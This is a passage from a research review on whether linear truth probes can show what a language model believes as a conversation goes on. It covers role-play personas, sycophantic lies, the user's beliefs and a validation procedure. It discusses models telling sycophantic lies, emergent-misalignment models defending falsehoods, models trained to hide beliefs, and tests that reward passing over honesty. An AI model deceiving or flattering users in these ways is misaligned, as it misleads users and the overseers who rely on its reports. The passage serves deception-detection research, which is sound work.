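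According to von Klinski and colleagues, *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2026) showed that the probes built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues can fail to generalize.

### Do role-playing models believe what they say?

Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes to test whether a model playing a historical figure adopts that figure's view of the world. Their 15 personas included Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they compared false statements that the person would have believed with false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible ether. Both kinds of statement are false, so a difference in truth can't explain a difference between their probe scores.

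In Llama 3.3 70B, a system prompt describing the persona raised the scores of falsehoods the persona believes relative to those it rejects by 0.86 on average, and the gap was positive for all 15 personas. The persona's view therefore affects the probe, but only slightly. The believed falsehoods still scored close to other false statements and far from the true ones.

Fine-tuning allowed a clearer comparison. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 300 replies in character, which raised the scores of the falsehoods the character believes by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material such as bad medical advice makes a model behave badly in general. That training raised the scores of some falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, by 0.28.

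The models' behaviour followed the same order. When the researchers supplied a false claim as the model's own and then challenged it, the role-playing models defended it 14% of the time and the misaligned model defended it 56% of the time. Because the behaviour matches the probe results, it is less likely that the probe tracked only wording.

To check whether the truth probe was tracking the persona's opinions, a second probe was trained to separate the falsehoods the persona believed from those it rejected. This second probe was 95.2% accurate, and its weights were almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's. The persona's opinions are therefore an unlikely explanation for the main result, although two probes with perpendicular weights can still give correlated scores.

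The main objection, which von Klinski and colleagues raise, is that the statements are placed in the user's message, and a model playing Darwin might never itself have made these claims about the ether. The model could also score a user's claim as false while treating its own persona's assertions differently. Sturgeon and colleagues write that moving the statements into the assistant's turn doesn't significantly change the results, but the appendix they cite for this compares probes before and after fine-tuning.

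The choice of layer also matters. The probe was trained on bare text, and in Llama it performed at chance on chat-formatted statements at layers 24 to 30 but reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. Several of the paper's supporting tables use layer 30. The 0.86 gap comes from layer 56, so it doesn't have this problem.

### The user's view

Turn 6, where the model repeats what the user has been arguing, most resembles the sycophantic lies that Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions without context, then asked again after a biography in which the user claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had AUROCs of around 0.55 on these lies, although they transferred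 well among facts, logic, fiction and ethics.

A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on all of them, so the model's activations did contain the information. Probes trained on four kinds of ordinary truth detected sycophantic lies better in the base model (0.74) than in the version trained for chat (0.62). The chat training seems to have moved sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods, which would make a standard truth probe worse at detecting them in a chat assistant.

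A model can represent a claim's truth and the user's opinion of it separately. In *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, Kamdar (2025) trained one probe for truth and another for the user's opinion in a compressed version of Qwen3-8B. He took 121 claims on subjects people often get wrong, such as whether honey goes bad, and had another model simulate users who believed each claim, disbelieved it or were unsure. Every claim appeared equally often with each opinion, so the user's opinion couldn't help the truth probe.

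In the longer conversations, the user revealed an opinion, talked about something else for three to six turns and then returned to the subject with a neutral question. At the end of that question, the truth probe was 78.3% accurate and the opinion probe 81.7%. Classifiers that used only word frequencies reached 54.5% and 57.9%, so neither probe was just detecting vocabulary.

Kamdar then blocked the final token's attention to the user's first message and retrained both probes. Accuracy for the user's opinion fell to between 38% and 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options, while accuracy for the truth stayed above 80%. The model seems to look up the user's opinion when needed. Adding an opinion vector to the model's activations did not reliably change its replies. Kamdar tested only one small model, and the users in the conversations never changed their minds. Still,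 the design shows how to separate the user's opinion from the truth in training.

### Running the checks at chosen turns

A researcher can adapt these tests to a long transcript by copying the transcript up to each of a few turns, say 1, 4 and 6, and adding a short test to each copy. Each test needs a few dozen claims that the model gets right as an ordinary assistant, some on the conversation's topic and some unrelated.

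Scoring both the true and the false answer after the same context removes the shortcut that the shared persona prompt was designed to remove. The factuality margin already compares answers this way. If a probe instead scores whatever the model says in each turn, changes in the scores may come from the context.

To test whether a probe is tracking compliance, we can have the added question require "air" or "water" in square brackets, then score all four combinations of answer and format. The scores below are invented.

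| Answer | Turn 1 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| True, right brackets | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| True, wrong brackets | +1.0 | -1.5 |
| False, right brackets | -1.0 | +0.5 |
| False, wrong brackets | -3.0 | -2.5 |

In turn 1, a true answer scores 4 points higher than a false one in the same format, and using the right brackets adds 2 points. By turn 6, truth adds only 1 point and the right brackets add 3. Comparing only the true answer in the wrong brackets with the false answer in the right ones would show a reversal in turn 6, even though truth still raises the score. Scoring all four combinations shows that the probe has become more sensitive to compliance and less sensitive to truth.

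Testing whether a probe tracks likelihood requires no extra text, because the replay that produces the activations also gives the probability of each supplied answer. The researcher can compute the margin separately for questions where the model assigns the true answer a higher probability and questions where it assigns the false answer a higher probability. If the margin is positive in one group and negative in the other, the probe is probably tracking likelihood.

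To test whether a probe is tracking the user's view, a researcher can make three copies of the same turn and end each with a message of similar length. The user favours water in one message, favours air in another and has no opinion in the third. The researcher then scores the same claims in each copy. Differences between the scores measure how much the user's latest stated view affects the probe. The comparison doesn't remove the effect of earlier arguments, which are in all three copies.

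The persona is harder to vary. Introducing a character like Nora in turn 6 would test whether the probe follows a described belief in a conversation of that length, but it might also displace the role the conversation had built up, so a null result would be weak evidence about that role.

All the checks should use one frozen probe. When *The Truth Was Never Gone* refitted a probe for each of 14 system prompts, AUROC on rival cases ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, whereas a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Refitting at every turn could likewise produce reversals that are artifacts of the fitting. But frozen probes can fail too. One fell to 0.282 when the model had to work out the bit from a comparison, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both frozen and refitted results shows how much a change in the trajectory depends on whether the probe is refitted.

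## What it takes to treat a trajectory as evidence of belief

A probe can pass every test for confounders and still not measure the kind of belief a researcher has in mind, because "what the model believes" during a conversation can mean at least three things.

### Three senses of belief

The default belief is the answer the model would give as an ordinary assistant if asked in a new conversation. The in-context belief is what the model treats as true at this point, given everything in the conversation. If a user mentions that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the model plans around Thursday. When the model plays a character, the character's view is what that character believes. A model can write a detective who is sure of the wrong suspect and still plot the next chapter around the real murderer.

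The default belief can't change between turn 1 and turn 6, because a conversation doesn't alter the model's weights. A trajectory can therefore show at most that the in-context belief or the character's view has moved away from the default.

In turn 6 of the conversation about the speed of sound, the model answers that sound travels faster in air. Whether this is a lie depends on how the model got there:

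| Explanation of turn 6 | Default belief | In-context belief | Character's view | Is the answer a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is humouring the user | Water | Water | No character | Yes |
| The user has persuaded the model | Water | Air | No character | No, it is a mistake |
| The model is playing someone who thinks so | Water | Water | Air | Only if the user takes the answer as the model's own |

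A researcher needs the default belief to find out whether a model contradicts what it learned in training. Judging whether a reply is sincere requires the in-context belief, because comparing the reply with the default belief would make a persuaded model look like a liar. Judging whether a character in a story is lying to another requires that character's view. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026) describes the usual approach to detecting deception as looking for statements that a model makes but internally represents as false. That approach works only if the probe reads the in-context belief.

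Some evidence suggests that models represent these views separately. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on individual attention heads while models read stories in which the main character might be mistaken. Many heads carried information about what an all-knowing observer would believe. Most heads carried none about the character's belief, but probes on a small group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy.

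*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* reports an experiment on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Swapping the stored content of a character's belief into the computation for a question about reality moved the result 87% to 95% of the way toward the answer that fit the belief. The models seem to keep both kinds of content in the same place and use a separate mechanism to choose between them. If they treat truth the same way, a probe that reads only the stored content can't show whose view that content represents.

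### Levinstein and Herrmann's objections

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested the two earliest kinds of truth probe. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters, where it classified scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy. On negated versions of such facts, accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the affirmative versions of these facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. The other probe, contrast-consistent search, reached at most 57% accuracy, and in two of the three layers tested it had mostly learned which sentences contained a negation.

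Later probes handle negation much better, but two of Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objections still apply. One is that researchers can confidently label only uncontroversial statements, and among those, the true ones are also the ones that most people believe, that appear in textbooks or that scientists support. More data of the same kind can't separate these properties, but a conversation can, for example when a user claims that most engineers now reject the textbook figure. If the probe's score then falls, it may have been tracking popularity.

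The other objection is that an accurate probe may not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. This person can make excellent forecasts from the uncle's advice alone by reversing it. But the forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, and he doesn't use them when he buys stocks. Similarly, training optimizes a probe for accurate outputs, whether or not the model uses the information as the probe does.

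This objection is especially serious when a researcher refits a probe during a conversation. Suppose the user has persuaded the model by turn 6, so that it now represents the false claim the way it used to represent true ones. A probe refitted on turn 6 with factual labels could learn to reverse that representation and give the true claim a high score. The trajectory would then stay flat even though the in-context belief had changed. Refitting shows whether the facts are still recoverable from the activations, not whether the model still believes them. Correcting a shift with a constant doesn't carry this risk.

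### Four standards, extended over turns

In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four standards for deciding whether a representation is belief-like. Each standard is a matter of degree. They wrote the standards for a single moment, so the right-hand column below extends their proposal.

| Standard | At one moment | Over a series of turns |
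|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe is mostly right about facts the model should know | It stays right about facts that the conversation gives no reason to doubt |
| Coherence | Scores agree across rewordings, negations and combinations of claims | Scores also change only when something relevant has been said |
| Uniformity | One decoding method works across subjects | The same method works in every turn |
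| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | It still relies on it in late turns, in the same way |

Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, since anyone who controls a model's evidence can lead it into false beliefs. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains why models perform well. In a long conversation, the user may supply such misleading evidence, so the baseline questions are the right test of accuracy.

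Uniformity is harder to judge. Herrmann and Levinstein count it as a different decoding method if a model stores truth along one direction but flips the sign for some subjects. When a conversation reverses a probe's scores on chakras but not on general facts, the model may have flipped the sign for that subject, or it may now be treating false claims about chakras as true. Both would produce the same scores, so a researcher has to check which claims the model goes on to use.

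Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four standards with linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed later behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects. Coherence was moderate. These results are good evidence that large models have something belief-like, particularly in individual heads. But consistency across datasets doesn't guarantee consistency from one turn to the next, and an argumentative user puts the most strain on coherence, which was the weakest of the four results.

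#### Coherence and irrelevant text

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on coherence. They placed one or more premises before a hypothesis and measured how the premises changed the hypothesis's probe score. On school science questions, a logistic regression probe for Llama2-7b gave hypotheses without premises an average probability of 0.50. The average rose to 0.78 after supporting premises and fell to 0.24 after contradicting ones. The probe had been trained without any premises, so scores along a truth direction learned from isolated claims can shift appropriately with context.

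It also responded to irrelevant context. On average, premises from unrelated material changed the probability 0.90 times as much as the real premises did, and random characters changed it 1.04 times as much. Training on examples with premises lowered these figures to 0.58 and 0.52. A drop after the user's objection in turn 2 therefore has to be compared with the drop after filler of the same length.

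Schouten and colleagues also compared two versions of OLMo-7B. In the later layers, the version trained to follow instructions depended more on whether a premise was asserted or denied. They suggest that this training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own assessment. If that holds for current assistants, a user might lower the score of a true claim just by denying it. The problem extends beyond truth probes. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) found that probes for other people's beliefs lost accuracy after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning.

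Probability theory gives a stricter test of coherence over time. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who learns E should replace each probability P(H) with P(H | E). Suppose a model gives 0.95 to the claim that sound travels faster in water than in air, and a retired engineer denies it. If the denial is three times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, the odds should fall from 19 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1, and the probability to 0.86. If the engineer repeats the denial in the next turn, the model has learned almost nothing new, so the probability should barely move. A score that falls by a similar amount with every repetition isn't following the evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein mention this updating rule but don't require models to obey it, partly because philosophers disagree about whether people must.

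#### Use after a long exchange

A researcher can test use by changing the representation and observing what the model does. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain. If an intervention makes the model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, it should start recommending something else. For the speed of sound, a researcher could shift the model's representation of the true claim, that sound travels faster in water than in air, towards false. The researcher could then ask which of two microphones at the same distance from an explosion would detect it first, one underwater or one in air. A changed answer would show that the model uses the representation in its reasoning, and not just to answer "true" or "false".

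*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) comes closest to testing this in a conversation. It studied retraction, where a model admits that an answer it just gave was wrong. Models tended to retract answers they internally represented as incorrect and stand by those they represented as correct, even when the representation was factually wrong. Steering a model towards treating its answer as correct suppressed retractions, and steering it the other way made them much more likely. The representation therefore affects what the model says next about its own claim, which is much of what we expect of a belief.

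Schouten and colleagues found a smaller effect on inference. When they moved Llama2-13b's representations of the premises towards falsehood, the probability of hypotheses that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points. Neither experiment shows that a model keeps using the probed direction in the same way throughout a long conversation. The effect of Lampinen and colleagues' steering vector reversed after one conversation but not after another, so a result from turn 1 may not hold in turn 6.

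### A graded notion of belief

Someone monitoring a chat assistant could reply that these standards are too strict. Herrmann and Levinstein treat the standards as matters of degree and count a representation as belief-like partly because it is useful to do so. Mendozza and Søgaard relate their results to minimal functionalism, roughly the view that a state is a belief if it does enough of what beliefs do. On such a view, a belief could last only a few turns, in only one context, and still be worth tracking.

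*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a hidden variable that any single response reflects only noisily. It infers the belief from a model's responses to several prompts, in settings such as screening for kidney disease and the deception game Werewolf. A probe score could be another noisy measurement of the belief.

The reply is convincing when the probe is used as an alarm. If a low margin in turn 5 predicts that the model will give bad advice in turn 6, a company can send the conversation to a reviewer without deciding whether the model was persuaded or playing along. The probe only has to predict better than simpler signals, such as the turn number or the model's own answer. But the alarm doesn't justify saying that the model lied or changed its mind. To make either claim, researchers have to distinguish between the explanations.

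### How much a reversal should change our minds

Suppose a factuality margin has turned negative by turn 6, and that there are only two possible explanations. Either the model has revised its in-context belief, or it is playing a role. Bayes' rule gives the odds of a revision once we have seen the reversal:

odds after = odds before × P(reversal | revision) / P(reversal | role-play)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reversals appear in 90% of real revisions and 80% of role-plays. The ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. If 20% of such conversations involve a real revision, a reversal raises the odds of one from 0.25 to 0.28, and the probability from 20% to 22%. Although the probe detects most real revisions, a reversal is very weak evidence of one because role-play produces reversals nearly as often.

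More turns add little evidence. Multiplying by 1.125 for each of six reversed turns would raise the probability to 34%, but that assumes the turns are independent. If the model is playing a role, it is probably playing the same role in all six.

A control that distinguishes the two explanations helps far more. After turn 6, the researcher could copy the conversation, add a message saying that any role-play is over, and measure the margin again. Suppose that, among conversations with a reversal, the reversal persists after this message in 80% of revisions but only 10% of role-plays. Persistence then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the probability of a revision from 22% to 69%. If the reversal disappears, the probability falls to 6%.

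Such a control could err in either direction. A persuaded model might take the message as a hint that its earlier answers were wrong, and a role-playing model might stay in its role. The self-critique that Lampinen and colleagues added to the chakras conversation was a rough version of this control, but its result was ambiguous because the margin recovered only partly.

The result also depends on how well the researcher knows the rates. If the 10% came from 2 persistent reversals in 20 role-plays, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Even if the 80% were exact, the probability of a revision given a persistent reversal would then be between about 40% and 95%. A full calculation must also include the chance that the probe has stopped working. Above all, estimating any of these rates requires conversations in which someone already knows what happened.

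### What a probe adds to asking the model

Asking a model what it believes is easier than probing its activations, and it works on models whose activations outsiders can't see. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned models before and after long interactions. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing an action or a tool implied a position, as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. After debates with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% and its behaviour by 40.6%. For Claude 4 Sonnet the figures were 24.9% and 40.0%, so asking alone would have understated how much its behaviour changed.

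The two measures also changed at different speeds. When one model tried to persuade another over 2 to 10 rounds, stated beliefs mostly changed early, while behaviour kept shifting as the conversation went on. Grok 4's stated beliefs also moved by 27.2% without persuasion, after it read long political texts. When Geng and colleagues masked the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question, the shifts didn't consistently shrink. They infer that a text's overall framing matters more than specific information in it. This doesn't look like a belief responding to evidence, although selecting sentences by similarity could have missed relevant ones.

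These results don't show which sense of belief changed. The debates required each model to take a side, so part of the shift may be role-play. When a model states a new position but acts on the old one, a probe might show which of the two the model currently treats as true. Geng and colleagues left the study of internal representations to future work, and most of their questions are about values, so they have no factual answers from which to build a factuality margin.

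A probe that agrees with the model's answer can still reveal that answer before the model gives it. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe with attention weighting predicted a reasoning model's final answer with 88% accuracy from activations recorded during the reasoning. A linear probe reached only 32%, close to the 28% of an attention probe trained on random labels, so accuracy depended heavily on the kind of probe.

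Disagreements between the probe and the answer are more informative than agreements, but if lies are rare, most disagreements are probe errors. Suppose a model is insincere in 20 of 1,000 answers, and a probe identifies the in-context belief correctly 90% of the time. The probe contradicts 18 of the 20 insincere answers, but also 98 of the 980 sincere ones, so only 16% of the 116 disagreements involve an insincere answer. In the other 884 cases, the probe and the answer agree, which supports what we would have assumed anyway, that the answer is sincere.

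Disagreements are hard to check because the usual sources of labels don't work for them. The model's answer can't serve as the label because it may be insincere, and neither can the facts, because the model may believe something false. Researchers often build training sets from questions that the model answers correctly, which leaves out the cases where belief, answer and fact differ. Asking the model more questions may also become less reliable over time. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* warns that training on behavioural tests could reward models for passing the tests rather than for being honest.

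### Conversations in which the right belief is known

One solution is to build conversations in which a program can compute what the model should believe. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called BeliefTrack. In one of its two tasks, the model tries to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Each turn gives the model three numbers, such as 3, 8 and 1, and whether they fit the rule. The program removes every candidate rule that conflicts with the evidence, and the rules that remain are the correct belief state for that turn. The other task does the same for faults in an electrical circuit.

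BeliefTrack counts three kinds of failure. In a failed stay, the model changes its belief state after evidence that adds nothing new. In a failed update, it doesn't revise its state properly after a correction to earlier evidence. In a failed isolation, irrelevant remarks disturb a state that the model otherwise gets right. On the rule task, Qwen3.5-9B's failure rates were 47.0% for stay, 60.0% for update and 83.7% for isolation. These rates are strict because a conversation counts as a failure if the model makes the error in any of several repeated runs. Among the irrelevant remarks, appeals to authority disturbed the state most, so a user's claim to be a sonar engineer may disturb it too.

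Reinforcement learning with the computed states as the target cut failure rates by 70.9% on average, and steering the activations cut them by 46.1%. The steering result suggests that the activations contain something worth probing, but Xu and colleagues investigated it with prompts rather than a frozen truth probe.

The program computes the belief state that the evidence supports, which may differ from what the model believes. If the model gives the wrong set of rules, the program can't show whether the model represents the right set but misreports it. The benchmark could still supply much of the data needed to estimate the likelihood ratio. A correction that the model accepts and then uses in later turns is a good example of a real revision. For a matching example of role-play, a researcher could ask the model to speak as a character who missed the correction. The program can compute that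 character's belief state too.

Exact belief states can also be calculated in much longer contexts. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit symbols along the way. The belief state at each symbol is the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. Linear probes recovered these probabilities from activations after more than 15,000 tokens, and the experiment tested whether the probes were picking up more than the model's prediction of the next symbol. The probabilities therefore remain linearly readable far into a context. However, the probes were fitted separately to each sequence, using 1,000 positions for training and 4,000 for testing, so a single frozen probe might not work on every sequence.

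Planted facts give the same control in ordinary language. A researcher might invent an island, so that the model has no default belief about its ferry, and tell the model in turn 2 that the last ferry leaves at 6:40. In turn 4 an official notice moves the departure to 7:15, and in turn 5 the user asks for a story about a passenger who hasn't seen the notice. The in-context belief should now be 7:15 and the passenger's view 6:40, so the probe's scores for the two times show which one it follows. The model might just be repeating the most recent time in the text, so the researcher should also ask it whether someone who arrives at 7:00 can still catch the ferry.

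Neither method produces a model with its own reason to lie. That requires models trained to hold and hide a belief, whose other behaviour confirms that they hold it, such as those Cooney and colleagues built. Fine-tuning may have weakened the probes on those models, so it is best to report their results separately from results on planted facts.

### A validation procedure

The following steps, taken in order, would justify reading a trajectory as evidence of belief. The early steps take little work and rule out many probes before the laborious ones begin.

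1. Decide which sense of belief the claim concerns, and write down in advance which results would count against it.
2. Establish the default belief in fresh conversations, using several wordings of each question and repeated samples.
3. Choose the probe, layer, read position, pooling rule and threshold on separate conversations, then freeze them.
4. At each length of interest, check that the probe is accurate on undisputed facts and consistent across negations and rewordings. Compare the effect of relevant messages with that of irrelevant ones, and compare the probe with others trained on random labels.
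5. Run confounder tests such as those of von Klinski and colleagues at early, middle and late turns.
6. Steer along the probe's direction in a late turn and see whether the model's answers to downstream questions change. Steer by the same amount in random directions for comparison.
7. Run the frozen probe on conversations with known revisions, known role-plays and known lies. Count how often each produces the pattern of interest, with and without a control that ends the role.
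8. Score the conversations under study. Report the probability of each explanation with its range, and list the turns where the probe and the model's answer disagree.

If a probe fails step 4 at some conversation lengths, its scores at those lengths can't be used to interpret the trajectory. A probe that passes steps 4 and 5 but fails step 6 may still work as an alarm, but there is little reason to call its scores beliefs. Step 7 needs the most work, because the known cases have to resemble the conversations under study. Rates from a number game or a ferry timetable may not carry over to an argument about consciousness, so at least some of the known cases should involve a persistent user and a subject about which the model starts with a firm default belief.
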